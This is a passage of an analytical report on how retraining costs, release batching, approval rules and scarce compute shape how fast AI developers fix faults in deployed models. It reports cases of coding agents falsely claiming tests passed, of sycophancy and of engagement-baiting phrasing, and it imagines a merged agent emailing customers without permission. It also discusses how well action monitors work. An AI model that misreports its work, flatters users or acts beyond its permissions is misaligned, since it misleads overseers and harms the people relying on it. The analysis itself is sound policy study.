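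Training specialists separately can reduce the amount of training but not the amount of testing, because a merge can change behavior in every domain. Xiaomi's merged model scored higher than the best available teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software, the student trailed the teacher by 6.4 points before the merge and gained 5.6. On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, the student trailed by 9.2 points and gained only 2.9. A correction to one specialist could likewise carry over to the merged model almost fully or lose most of its effect.

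In the same comparison, the merge seems to have made the student worse at creative writing. Its score was 90.1 before the merge, at least as high as any of the other teachers' scores, and 86.2 afterward. A developer that tested only the domain it meant to correct would miss a change like this.

### DeepSeek's refresh of V4-Flash

DeepSeek says that its software for RL and merging substantially speeds up its releases. It released the official version of V4-Flash on July 31, 2026, 14 weeks after the preview. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026), DeepSeek had retrained the model but kept its structure and size. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Flash Model as China's AI Race Intensifies* (2026) reports that the gains came entirely from post-training, and that the release slightly missed its mid-July target.

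The update raised the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, from 7.3 to 54.4, according to a copy of the model card in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. On Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a command line, the score rose from 61.8 to 82.7. The updated model outscored the preview of V4-Pro on all nine benchmarks in the card, although it has about a quarter as many active parameters. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that it also rose from 40 to 50 points on an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

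DeepSeek did not explain how the new post-training differed from the old. It may have retrained one specialist, several or all of them, so we can't infer from the update how much compute it takes to correct one specialist. There is also no sign that DeepSeek was trying to correct a behavioral fault. All nine benchmarks measure coding or other agent work, and the model card describes the improvement as a gain in capability. A model could make all these gains and still misreport its work as often as before.

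The update does show that a developer can redo enough post-training to transform a model's abilities within about three months, without pretraining a new model. Three months is still a long time to wait for a fix, and the July update did not reach everyone at once. Developers could use it through DeepSeek's V4-Flash API or download the weights for free, but DeepSeek's app and website kept their existing models. The official V4-Pro followed on August 13, again with an emphasis on agent capabilities, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026).

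A later update came much sooner. DeepSeek's release list (2026) dates V4.1-Flash to September 10 and a revised version to October 17, a little over five weeks later. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) quotes the company as promising better benchmark scores, faster work and shorter outputs. Shorter outputs are a change in behavior that users may welcome, but DeepSeek advertised them as a gain in efficiency. Neither update is evidence of how quickly the company would correct a problem like dishonesty.

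### Faults that cross domains

Honesty and deference to instructions matter in every domain. An agent can invent a test result, a source or a sales figure, and it can ignore a user's limits in any kind of task. Xiaomi treats safety as a domain with its own specialist, which makes sense for teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests. But if the developer sends every coding task to the coding specialist, the safety specialist doesn't affect how the agent reports its coding work.

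A developer could correct each specialist that misreports, but correcting all ten would cost more than rerunning mixed RL, as the bottom row of the table shows. The developer could instead teach honest reporting before the specialists split off, which in Xiaomi's version means training one fine-tuned model. It would then have to repeat the specialists' RL, and they could learn to misreport again from any reward that had favored false reports.

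Correcting the student during the merge would take less compute than retraining the specialists. Xiaomi's formula already allows for a reward based on outcomes, which a developer could use to penalize false reports in every domain. The penalty would have to outweigh the specialists' contributions. In the earlier example, the coding specialist contributes +0.59 when the student falsely writes "passed". If the outcome's advantage is −1 and α is 0.5, the total is still +0.09, so training makes the false report slightly more likely. With α at 1, the total is −0.41, and the false report becomes less likely. But once the student's probability of writing "passed" falls to 30%, the specialist's contribution rises to ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about +1.10, which would cancel the penalty. To reduce the probability further, the developer would need a larger α or a corrected specialist.

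Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. Thinking Machines Lab describes its distillation measure as "unhackable" because a student can score well only by doing what its teacher would probably do. That protects against a student that tricks its grader, but it doesn't help if the teacher cheats. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student model picked up its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, without any reward for completing tasks. That habit was useful, and the experiment did not involve a harmful one, but the method doesn't distinguish useful habits from harmful ones.

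A fault can outlast the specialist that introduced it. Xiaomi used earlier specialists to write the responses in its fine-tuning data, and it proposes turning merged students into the next generation of specialists. If an earlier coding specialist misreported its work, its false reports could remain in the fine-tuning data after the developer corrected that specialist. OpenAI's goblins spread similarly, from rewarded outputs into later training data.

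A merged model may have faults that none of its specialists had. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that developers have to decide how a merge handles conflicts between behaviors from different domains. For example, a coding specialist might learn to keep working without interruption, while a specialist in office tasks learns to ask before it contacts anyone. Both habits are reasonable where the specialists learned them. But if a user asks the merged model to fix a billing program and tell the affected customers, it might treat the whole job as coding and email the customers without asking. Testing each specialist in its own domain would not reveal this fault.

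## Deciding whether to ship a fix now or hold it

Once a developer has a working correction, whether from retraining one specialist or the whole model, it still has to decide when to release it. The third premise of the argument is that developers make corrections less often when each one costs more. A simple calculation supports this, provided that the harm from faults doesn't rise with the cost. It also suggests that developers will fix severe faults quickly even when releases are expensive.

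### How often to release fixes

Suppose a developer finds faults at a steady rate and holds the fixes back so that they ship together, which is known as batching. Four quantities matter:

- a is the number of faults the developer finds each month.
- h is the harm that each unfixed fault causes per month, in dollars.
- K is the cost of one release, however many fixes it contains.
- T is the number of months between releases.

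Between two releases, the developer finds aT faults. A fault that turns up on the first day waits T months for its fix, and one that turns up on the last day hardly waits at all, so the average wait is T/2. Waiting therefore costs aT × h × T/2, or ahT²/2. Adding K and dividing by T gives the average cost per month:

monthly cost = K/T + ahT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −K/T² + ah/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

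T = √(2K/(ah))

Businesses use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at once, with the delivery charge in place of K and the storage cost in place of the harm from waiting.

Suppose a release costs $20 million, the developer finds four faults a month, and each does $0.5 million of harm a month. The best interval between releases is then about 4.5 months. These inputs don't describe any real company.

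| Months between releases | Release costs per month | Harm from waiting per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.0 million | $1.0 million | $21.0 million |
| 2 | $10.0 million | $2.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 4.5 | $4.4 million | $4.5 million | $8.9 million |
| 9 | $2.2 million | $9.0 million | $11.2 million |
| 12 | $1.7 million | $12.0 million | $13.7 million |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. Waiting nine months instead of 4.5 raises it by only a quarter, so a developer loses fairly little by releasing early or late for some other reason, such as a competitor's launch.

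If K quadruples to $80 million, the best interval doubles to about nine months. If h also quadruples, to $2 million, the interval returns to 4.5 months. The third premise is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the interval grows only with the square root of the cost of a release, so a tenfold rise in that cost makes the interval about three times as long.

Harm could also grow as fast as costs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens AI models process worldwide is growing about tenfold a year. If the harm from a typical fault grew in proportion, the cost of a release would have to rise tenfold a year to keep the interval between releases the same. Harm could grow more slowly, since many of those tokens go to low-stakes uses such as search summaries, or faster if people give agents more important work.

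Waiting saves a developer money only on costs that several fixes can share. If each fix needs its own data and training, at a cost of c, this adds ac to the monthly cost, whatever the interval. The cost of writing examples for a short fine-tune is mostly of this kind. Fixes can share the cost of a reinforcement learning (RL) rerun, because one rerun can include many corrected graders. With the same faults and harm as before, the best interval would be just under a month if K were the $920,000 for an added RL stage, and nearly 17 months if it were the $281 million for a full rerun. The third premise therefore matters much more if the second, that a deep correction requires repeating much of the training, is also true.

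### When a single fault justifies its own release

Faults differ greatly in how much harm they do, and a developer doesn't have to treat them all alike. Suppose it finds a fault t months before a release that will happen anyway. Holding the fix costs ht, and shipping it separately costs K, so a separate release is worthwhile only if:

ht > K

With K at $20 million and the next release four months away, the rule gives very different answers for mild and severe faults:

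| Harm per month | Cost of waiting four months | Decision | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $2 million | Hold | 40 months |
| $10 million | $40 million | Ship now | 2 months |
| $100 million | $400 million | Ship now | 6 days |

The first row might describe a verbal habit that annoys users, and the second an agent that reports tests it never ran. If the developer found the second fault a month before the planned release, it would hold that fix too, because waiting would then cost $10 million.

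A separate release can also carry other fixes that are ready, so the decision should depend on their combined harm. Ten mild faults together do $5 million of harm a month, and with four months until the next scheduled release, holding all ten fixes costs as much as a separate release. An eleventh fault would justify releasing early. A severe fault can also justify an early release, and the mild fixes can then ship with it at little extra cost.

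A developer can also reduce the harm while it waits. If an extra instruction prevented 80% of the harm from the fault that causes $10 million a month, the harm would fall to $2 million a month and the longest acceptable wait would grow from two months to ten. The developer could then contain a severe fault at once and correct the model's weights in the next planned release.

Monitoring can play a similar role. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, describes a system at Anthropic that checks agents' actions before they carry them out. In August 2026, the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A developer can evidently screen actions at very large scale, but the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. A developer that overestimates how well its monitor works will hold the fix for too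 long.

### When other people bear the harm

A company deciding on its own when to ship a fix mainly considers the harm it pays for, such as lost customers, refunds and lawsuits. Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that a payment program passed its tests, and a shop that installs the program charges its customers twice. The shop and its customers lose money and time. The agent's developer might lose one subscription, or nothing if nobody traces the error to the agent.

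The square root again determines how much this distorts the schedule:

chosen interval ÷ best interval for everyone = √(total harm ÷ developer's own loss)

If the total harm is nine times the developer's own loss, the developer's release interval is three times too long. For example, a developer that loses $0.5 million a month from each fault would release every 4.5 months, as before. If the total harm from each fault is $4.5 million a month, the best interval is 1.5 months. Releasing every 4.5 months instead raises the combined cost of releases and harm from about $27 million to $45 million a month.

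The distortion is worse for single faults because the rule for them has no square root. If a fault costs the developer $1 million a month, the developer would release a separate fix only if the next release were more than 20 months away. If the same fault costs everyone together $9 million a month, the threshold should be a little over two months, which makes the developer's threshold nine times too long.

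Some faults may cost the developer nothing or even earn it money. A model that flatters its users, for example, might give them worse advice but keep them as customers, in which case the developer would have no commercial reason to fix the fault.

Legislation could make developers bear more of the harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. If this duty made the developer in the example pay for a quarter of the total harm instead of a ninth, its interval would be two times as long as it should be instead of three. The effect would depend on whether injured people could prove that a model caused the harm. The draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models, which could make each release slower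 or more expensive.

### What a release costs besides training

Before releasing a corrected model, a developer runs regression tests to check that the correction hasn't broken anything else, and safety evaluations to look for dangerous abilities and behavior. Customers then have to move to the new version. In the future, the developer may also need official approval.

Published prices suggest that standard tests are cheap for a large developer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost $40,000 for 21,730 rollouts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per rollout. An independent reproduction cost $46,000 for 242 runs, each taking an agent through a whole benchmark, or about $190 per run. But the most expensive run cost about ten thousand times as much as the cheapest.

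Models that reason at length cost more to test because they write more tokens. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, the testing company Artificial Analysis spent around $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and $2,400 on more than 80 others in early 2025. That is about $430 per reasoning model and at most $30 per model for the rest.

Checking a fix for a rare fault takes far more testing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something seriously objectionable in about one in 400 coding tasks. If a correction halved that rate, a developer would have to run about 19,000 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At $1.84 per task, the comparison would cost about $70,000. With long coding sessions at $50 each, it would cost $1.9 million, about twice as much as the added RL stage.

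Safety evaluations can also cost millions of dollars, as with OpenAI's $1.4 million jailbreak search. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimated that thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. These sums are well below the $20 million in the example, which K would reach only if the costs of training, staff time or switching versions were large.

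Testing also takes time, though not always much. According to thenote.app, outside safety researchers sometimes get only days to assess a model before its release, with limits on how often they can query it. If testing takes L months after the fixes are ready, it delays every fix by L months and raises the monthly cost by ahL. In the example, a month of testing adds $2 million to the monthly cost. The best interval stays the same because the added delay doesn't depend on how often the developer releases.

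Customers pay part of the cost of a release. A company that has built a product on a model may need to rewrite its prompts and repeat its tests whenever the model changes. If 10,000 business customers each spent $1,000 on this (an invented figure), a release would cost them $10 million. A developer that ignores this cost will tend to release more often than it should, which partly offsets the opposite effect of ignoring harm to others. If it bears half the full cost of a release and a ninth of the harm, the interval between its releases is about 2.1 times as long as it should be, instead of three times. A developer can keep the old version available so that customers can switch when they are ready, but those who stay on the old version still have its faults.

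### How approval rules would change the decision

Federal reviews of new frontier models in the United States are voluntary under a 2026 executive order, Roll Call reports. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would instead require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill has not become law.

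Suppose approval adds $5 million to the cost of each release and takes two months. The higher cost lengthens the best interval between releases from 4.5 months to five. The average wait for a fix rises from 2.2 months to 4.5, and nearly all of the increase comes from the approval time.

Approval could also delay fixes for severe faults. If the next planned release is four months away and already has approval, shipping a fix separately would deliver it only two months sooner. For the fault that does $10 million of harm a month, a separate release would prevent $20 million of harm at a cost of $25 million, so the developer would hold the fix. Without the approval rule, it would ship the fix at once. A fast procedure for corrections would avoid much of this delay. The calculation leaves out the main benefit of approval, which is that reviewers may stop a release that would introduce a serious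 new fault.

Much therefore depends on whether a corrected version of an approved model needs approval again. According to a July 2026 summary by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act attached publication duties to any "new or substantially modified" frontier model, though she has since revised the bill. Under wording like this, a short fine-tune might not trigger the duties but a full RL rerun probably would, which would give developers another reason to prefer small corrections.

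A threshold based on computing power raises a similar problem. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above such a threshold to submit their models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Every correction to a large model will exceed the threshold if a rule counts all the compute that has gone into the model, but few will if it counts only the new training.

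### Compute that a developer could use for something else

The rental price of chips can understate what a correction costs, because a developer that uses its chips for retraining can't use them to serve customers or train its next model. Suppose a release takes 5 million GPU-hours of training and testing. At $2 an hour, that compute costs $10 million, and staff and other expenses bring K to $20 million. If the developer could earn $6 per GPU-hour by serving customers, the compute would cost it $30 million instead, raising K to $40 million and the best interval from 4.5 months to 6.3.

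Compute appears to be scarce. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because it doesn't know how large the models behind the demand are. But it also notes that Anthropic had reduced customers' quotas during peak hours, which a company with plenty of spare chips would have little reason to do. An overview in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, updated on November 18, 2026, still describes demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

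Retraining is possible even when compute is scarce, because developers can bid for chips that other companies use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A developer may still be unable to get a large cluster at short notice, but smaller corrections are easier to fit in. Anthropic encourages customers to use its models outside peak hours, which suggests that some of its chips are less busy then. A developer could use such chips for a short fine-tune or to generate rollouts.

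Teams within a company also compete for chips. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If that compute cost $4.2 billion a quarter, the rough estimate given earlier for Anthropic's training budget, 6% would be about $250 million a quarter, or $19 million a week. A full RL rerun for the hypothetical frontier model would use more than three months' worth of this safety compute.

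The 6% figure is weak evidence of how readily Anthropic would spend compute on a correction. It covers a single week, and the company may count retraining a commercial model as ordinary development rather than safety work. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share doesn't measure its total effort on safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic adds that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated to slow down.

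Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work, among other measures. A reserve could make corrections faster even if it didn't make them cheaper. When a team has to take chips from the next model, a correction delays that model, whereas using chips already set aside for safety delays only other safety work.

### Where the calculation misleads

The formula treats K as fixed, but a large batch of fixes can be harder to test than a small one because the fixes may interact. For example, a correction that makes an agent more cautious might conflict with one that stops it from asking unnecessary questions. The developer in the example finds about 18 fixes in 4.5 months, which form 153 pairs that could interact, while 36 fixes would form 630. If checking each pair cost $50,000, the best interval would fall from 4.5 months to about 3.8, which favors smaller, more frequent releases.

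Other interactions between fixes are a reason to batch them. When a developer trains fixes into a model one after another, a later fix can undo an earlier one. Training them together lets the developer balance them in a single run and check for side effects only once.

A release can also introduce faults. If there is a 10% chance that a release contains a new fault that does $100 million of damage before anyone notices, the expected damage adds $10 million to K, and the best interval rises to 5.5 months. This assumes that the risk is the same for every release, however many fixes it contains. If each fix carries its own risk, batching doesn't reduce the total number of new faults, so the risk doesn't affect the interval.

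The harm from a fault may also grow while its fix waits. For example, people might share a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, so that more of them misuse the model each month. If the monthly harm from each fault starts at zero and rises steadily, the best interval between releases grows with the cube root of K, the cost of a release, instead of the square root. Quadrupling that cost would then lengthen the interval by about 59% instead of doubling it.

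The number of faults a developer finds depends partly on how hard it looks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's system for reviewing completed work flags about 100,000 conversation records a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the highest-priority ones go to human reviewers. More reviewers would probably find more faults, which would raise *a* and shorten the best interval. A company that looked less carefully would seem to have less reason to release fixes, even though its model was no better.

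The inputs are also too uncertain for the formula to predict any company's schedule. With four faults a month, a release cost of $5 million and harm of $5 million per fault give an interval of three weeks. Raising the release cost to $80 million and lowering the harm to $50,000 per fault lengthens the interval to more than two years. The formula is more useful for estimating how changes in costs or harm would affect the interval than for estimating the interval itself.

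Perhaps the most important thing it omits is that developers also release models for reasons other than fixing faults. If competition leads a company to release a new model every two months, a fix that can go into the next one waits a month on average, even if a separate release would be extremely expensive. But the fix has to be ready before the developer stops accepting changes. If that cutoff is a month before each release, the average wait is two months, and a fault found just after the cutoff waits three.

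## Checking the argument against the release record

If expensive retraining were making developers delay fixes, the time between releases would be growing, or known faults would be staying in deployed models longer. Release dates can show whether the gaps are growing, but measuring how long faults last requires tracking each one from its first report to the release of a retrained model that fixes it.

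The release dates give the argument little support. OpenAI and DeepSeek updated their main models more often in 2026 than in 2025, and Google kept up roughly the same pace. The record of individual faults is less reassuring, because developers left some unfixed until the next major model and seldom publish measurements of how well a fix worked.

### How to count releases

The check has four steps:

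1. List the dated releases of each developer's main text models.
2. Separate newly pretrained models from retrained versions of existing ones.
3. Count the days between consecutive releases, assign each gap to the year in which it ended, and take the median for each year.
4. Choose named faults and date both the first sign of each one and the first retrained model that addressed it.

The median is better than the average here because a single long gap can dominate a year with few releases.

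Most of the dates come from developers' own logs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* covers ChatGPT, and its *Changelog* covers the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. Google keeps a similar log for Gemini, and DeepSeek's *Change Log* goes back to 2024. Two Releasebot pages that copy the companies' notes, *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* and *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, supply dates missing from the logs for the last weeks of 2026. The counts run to mid-November 2026 for OpenAI and DeepSeek and to early December for Google. They leave out Anthropic, the company used in the earlier price comparisons, so they can't show whether it followed the same pattern.

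The simplest rule is to count the first text model that carries each new version number, including previews. Under this rule, OpenAI's o3 dates from the release of o3-mini, and GPT-5.3 dates from the release of a coding version.

| | September–December 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 (Sep 12) | o3 (Jan 31), GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), GPT-4.1 (Apr 14), o4-mini (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 13), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11) | GPT-5.3 (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5), GPT-5.5 (Apr 24), GPT-5.6 (Jul 9), GPT-6 (Sep 3), GPT-6.1 (Sep 29), GPT-6.2 (Nov 18) |
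| Google | Gemini 2.0 (Dec 11) | Gemini 2.5 (Mar 25), Gemini 3 (Nov 18) | Gemini 3.1 (Feb 19), 3.5 (May 19), 3.6 (Jul 21), 3.7 (Aug 13), 3.8 (Sep 2), Gemini 4 (Oct 13) |
| DeepSeek | V2.5 (Sep 5), V3 (Dec 26) | R1 (Jan 20), V3.1 (Aug 21), V3.2 (Sep 29) | V4 (Apr 24), V4.1 (Sep 10) |

Version numbers miss many changes to the models people use. A broader rule also counts each dated update to an existing model, but leaves out the smallest models and those built only for coding, images, voice or one scientific field. The two rules give quite different medians, in days:

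| | September–December 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, new version numbers | – | 46 | 50 |
| Google, new version numbers | – | 171 | 52 |
| DeepSeek, new version numbers | 112 | 39 | 173 |
| OpenAI, all releases and updates | 27 | 29 | 20 |
| Google, all releases and updates | 14 | 23 | 28 |
| DeepSeek, all releases and updates | 56 | 63 | 37 |

Version numbers alone are a poor guide to how Google's and DeepSeek's release rates changed. They suggest that Google sped up threefold and DeepSeek slowed down by a factor of four. Much of Google's apparent acceleration is due to a change in naming. In 2025, it released new previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and June without changing the number, while in the summer of 2026 it gave each new Flash model its own number. DeepSeek's figure for 2026 is the median of only two gaps, and the company updated V4 twice between them.

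The broader count is more relevant to corrections, since any update could include one. But it combines models for different users, so a person who uses only one of them gets updates less often than the table suggests. OpenAI also updated its everyday chat model more often, though. This was GPT-4o until August 2025 and has since been a series of successors, which OpenAI also offers in the API as its latest chat model. The median gap between new versions fell from 57 days in 2025 to 35 days in 2026, up to the update of October 7.

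The fastest run of releases came from Google in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. All four reached the API within 36 days: Argon on October 13, Carbon on November 10, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18. That pace would be hard to explain if every release required months of new training, though Google may have trained the four models at the same time and released them one by one.

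Neon also shows that a release may have little to do with correcting faults. On Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, it scored one point higher than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. The saving came entirely from lower prices per token, since Neon generated about 15% more tokens. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) likewise presented the model as a cheaper way to do complex coding and analysis.

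### New base models and retrained ones

If most frequent releases are retrained versions of an existing base, they show that developers can afford to repeat a lot of post-training.

OpenAI's releases in 2024 and 2025 seem to have been mostly retrained versions. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, OpenAI released at least five flagship models on that base in the 15 months from o1 to GPT-5.2. The pretraining losses discussed earlier support this for o1 and o3. For the GPT-5 series, SemiAnalysis is the only source. It published the claim in January 2026, so the claim doesn't cover GPT-5.3 or later models. SemiAnalysis also reported that OpenAI had by then fixed its problems with pretraining, which makes new bases more likely in those later models.

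DeepSeek identifies one of its releases, the July 2026 refresh of V4-Flash, as purely retrained. V4 was newly pretrained, and V4.1 almost certainly was too, since DeepSeek describes it as the smallest model in a new family with a different architecture. Google's log doesn't show which Gemini models share a base model.

Comparing OpenAI with Google offers a rough test of whether heavy post-training slows releases. SemiAnalysis estimated that, at launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training had used less than 5% as much compute as its pretraining. It believed that Google did more post-training for Gemini 3, but still little compared with other leading developers. OpenAI relied on RL for most of its progress. Yet in 2025 OpenAI introduced new version numbers far more often than Google, and on the broader count the two companies were close, at 29 and 23 days between releases. If costly post-training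 were the main thing delaying releases, OpenAI should have released models much less often than Google.

Two companies are too few to settle the question, and they differ in many other ways. But the comparison suggests one reason growth in RL might have made releases more frequent. A developer that can improve a model substantially through post-training doesn't have to wait for a new base model, even if the post-training is expensive.

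The interval formula from the previous section gives a more exact prediction. Earlier estimates implied that Anthropic and OpenAI's spending on post-training compute rose seven- to tenfold a year. If the cost of a release had grown equally fast and nothing else had changed, the best interval between releases would have grown by a factor of √7 to √10, or about 2.6 to 3.2, each year. The gap for OpenAI's everyday chat model would then have grown from 57 days in 2025 to between 150 and 180 days in 2026, but it fell to 35 days.

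Something else clearly changed. Company-wide spending includes experiments, so the cost of one release probably rose more slowly than the total. The harm from faults may have grown as more people used the models, and competition may have become fiercer. Cost may therefore still have affected timing even though the prediction failed, but if it did, other changes more than cancelled the effect.

### Following faults to a retrained fix

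A short gap between releases helps users only if the next release fixes the fault that affects them. Five faults have dates clear enough to follow. The start date is either the release of the model with the fault or the developer's first published account of the fault. The end date is the release of the first retrained model that could have included a fix.

| Fault | Start | Retrained model | Delay | How the fix arrived |
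|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | April 25, 2025 | August 7, 2025, at the earliest | At least 104 days | With GPT-5, if at all |
| GPT-5 Instant handles distressed users less well than GPT-5 Thinking | August 7, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | 57 days | In its own update |
| DeepSeek V3.1 mixes Chinese and English | August 21, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | 32 days | In a small update |
| GPT-5.3 Instant uses teasers to prolong conversations | March 3, 2026 | March 16, 2026 | 13 days | In its own update |
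| GPT-5.6 Sol misreports its coding work | July 9, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 56 days | With GPT-6 Astra |

The longest delay involved GPT-4o's flattery, a fault that OpenAI contained within days. On April 25, 2025, the company finished rolling out an update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

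Restoring an old version of a model removes a new fault but doesn't correct anything. OpenAI promised further improvements, but its release notes list no retrained GPT-4o after the rollback. The only later entry that spring about the model's behavior, dated May 12, describes a change to its instructions for generating images. The next new version of the everyday chat model was GPT-5, released on August 7. That is the earliest possible date for a listed fix, but the GPT-5 entry doesn't mention sycophancy, so it isn't evidence that the new model fixed the problem.

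OpenAI's rollback removed most of the harm from the delay, because the restored version had more balanced responses. Under the earlier rule for single faults, that removed most of the reason to hurry out a separate release. The rollback also undid the update's other improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data.

This case is also direct evidence that OpenAI batches changes. OpenAI said that for each major update it tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one retrained model and tests that. It had released five such updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks, but didn't make clear whether the five included the April update. The release notes list five general updates between August 2024 and March 2025, which would make April's the sixth, but OpenAI may have counted differently.

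Batching the changes seems to have contributed to the fault. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. A slower schedule with larger batches would have given changes like these more opportunities to interact.

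**Conversations with distressed users.** In this case, OpenAI first contained the problem by sending sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models, and later corrected the weights of its faster chat model, GPT-5 Instant. In an update on October 3, 2025, it trained GPT-5 Instant, with guidance from mental health experts, to recognize signs of mental and emotional distress more accurately. It then sent the sensitive parts to GPT-5 Instant instead, which OpenAI said now handled them as well as GPT-5 Thinking did.

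OpenAI released the update 41 days before GPT-5.1. This is the clearest case of a developer retraining a model to deal with a serious problem and releasing the result separately. The release notes don't give rates from before and after, though, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The delay was 154 days instead of 57 if counted from May 2, when OpenAI linked GPT-4o's sycophancy to mental health and emotional dependence, but people were using a different model for three months of that time.

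**Smaller faults at OpenAI and DeepSeek.** OpenAI made the quickest retrained fix, updating the style of GPT-5.3 Instant 13 days after its release to cut down on phrases such as "You'll never believe…" at the end of answers. DeepSeek took 32 days to respond to users' complaints about V3.1, which sometimes mixed Chinese and English or produced stray characters. Its update, V3.1-Terminus, also improved the model's work as a coding and search agent. DeepSeek reported that the mixing became less common but gave no figures.

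Developers sometimes took longer to fix faults that probably mattered at least as much to users. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 with a tendency to make things up, and 128 days later DeepSeek released an update that it said significantly reduced this. The update also raised the model's scores in mathematics and coding. Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash 63 days after 3.5 Flash and said the new model resolved developers' complaints about wordy output. In both cases the fix came with a more capable model, so the developer had reasons to retrain that were unrelated to the fault.

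**Misreported coding work** matters most for the argument because it affects long agent tasks, where RL is most expensive. GPT-6 Astra came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 and made 75% fewer false reports in OpenAI's comparison, described earlier. This is the only one of the five faults in the table for which OpenAI or DeepSeek published a measured change.

The fix came with a new flagship model, and not every GPT-5.6 Sol user would have switched to it immediately. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 75 days after GPT-5.6. Customers who stayed with the Sol line for its price would have waited at least that long for the fix, and possibly longer, because Astra's test results don't show how honestly GPT-6 Sol reports its work.

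The three fixes that developers released in small updates all concerned chat or language, while the fix for a coding agent's dishonesty came with a major model. We would expect this if agent faults cost more to correct. Another possible explanation, from SemiAnalysis, is that OpenAI gives its consumer models additional post-training aimed at behavior. The company may have a routine for adjusting the chat model that it lacks for coding agents. Either explanation could be right, since the cases are few and were chosen because their dates are public.

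### Delays that have little to do with compute

Some faults persist through many releases because nobody has found the cause. The goblin habit described earlier lasted from GPT-5.1, which came out on November 13, 2025, to at least GPT-5.5, which reached the API 162 days later. In between, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.4 and updated the chat versions of two of them. Each of these was an opportunity to ship a fix, but cheaper retraining would not have helped until OpenAI found the cause.

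A fault can last for weeks even when fixing it requires no training. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, and mistakenly reduced it at the extended thinking setting too. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, 25 days later. The fix took nearly twice as long as the retrained update to GPT-5.3 Instant's phrasing. OpenAI was faster to fix a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, doing so three days after their release.

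Longer delays, such as the 56-day wait for a more honest coding agent, may therefore include weeks spent noticing the problem, finding its source and building tests, as well as training. Developers don't publish how long each step took, so outsiders can't tell how much sooner the fix would have arrived if compute had been free.

### Evidence that scarce compute lengthens gaps

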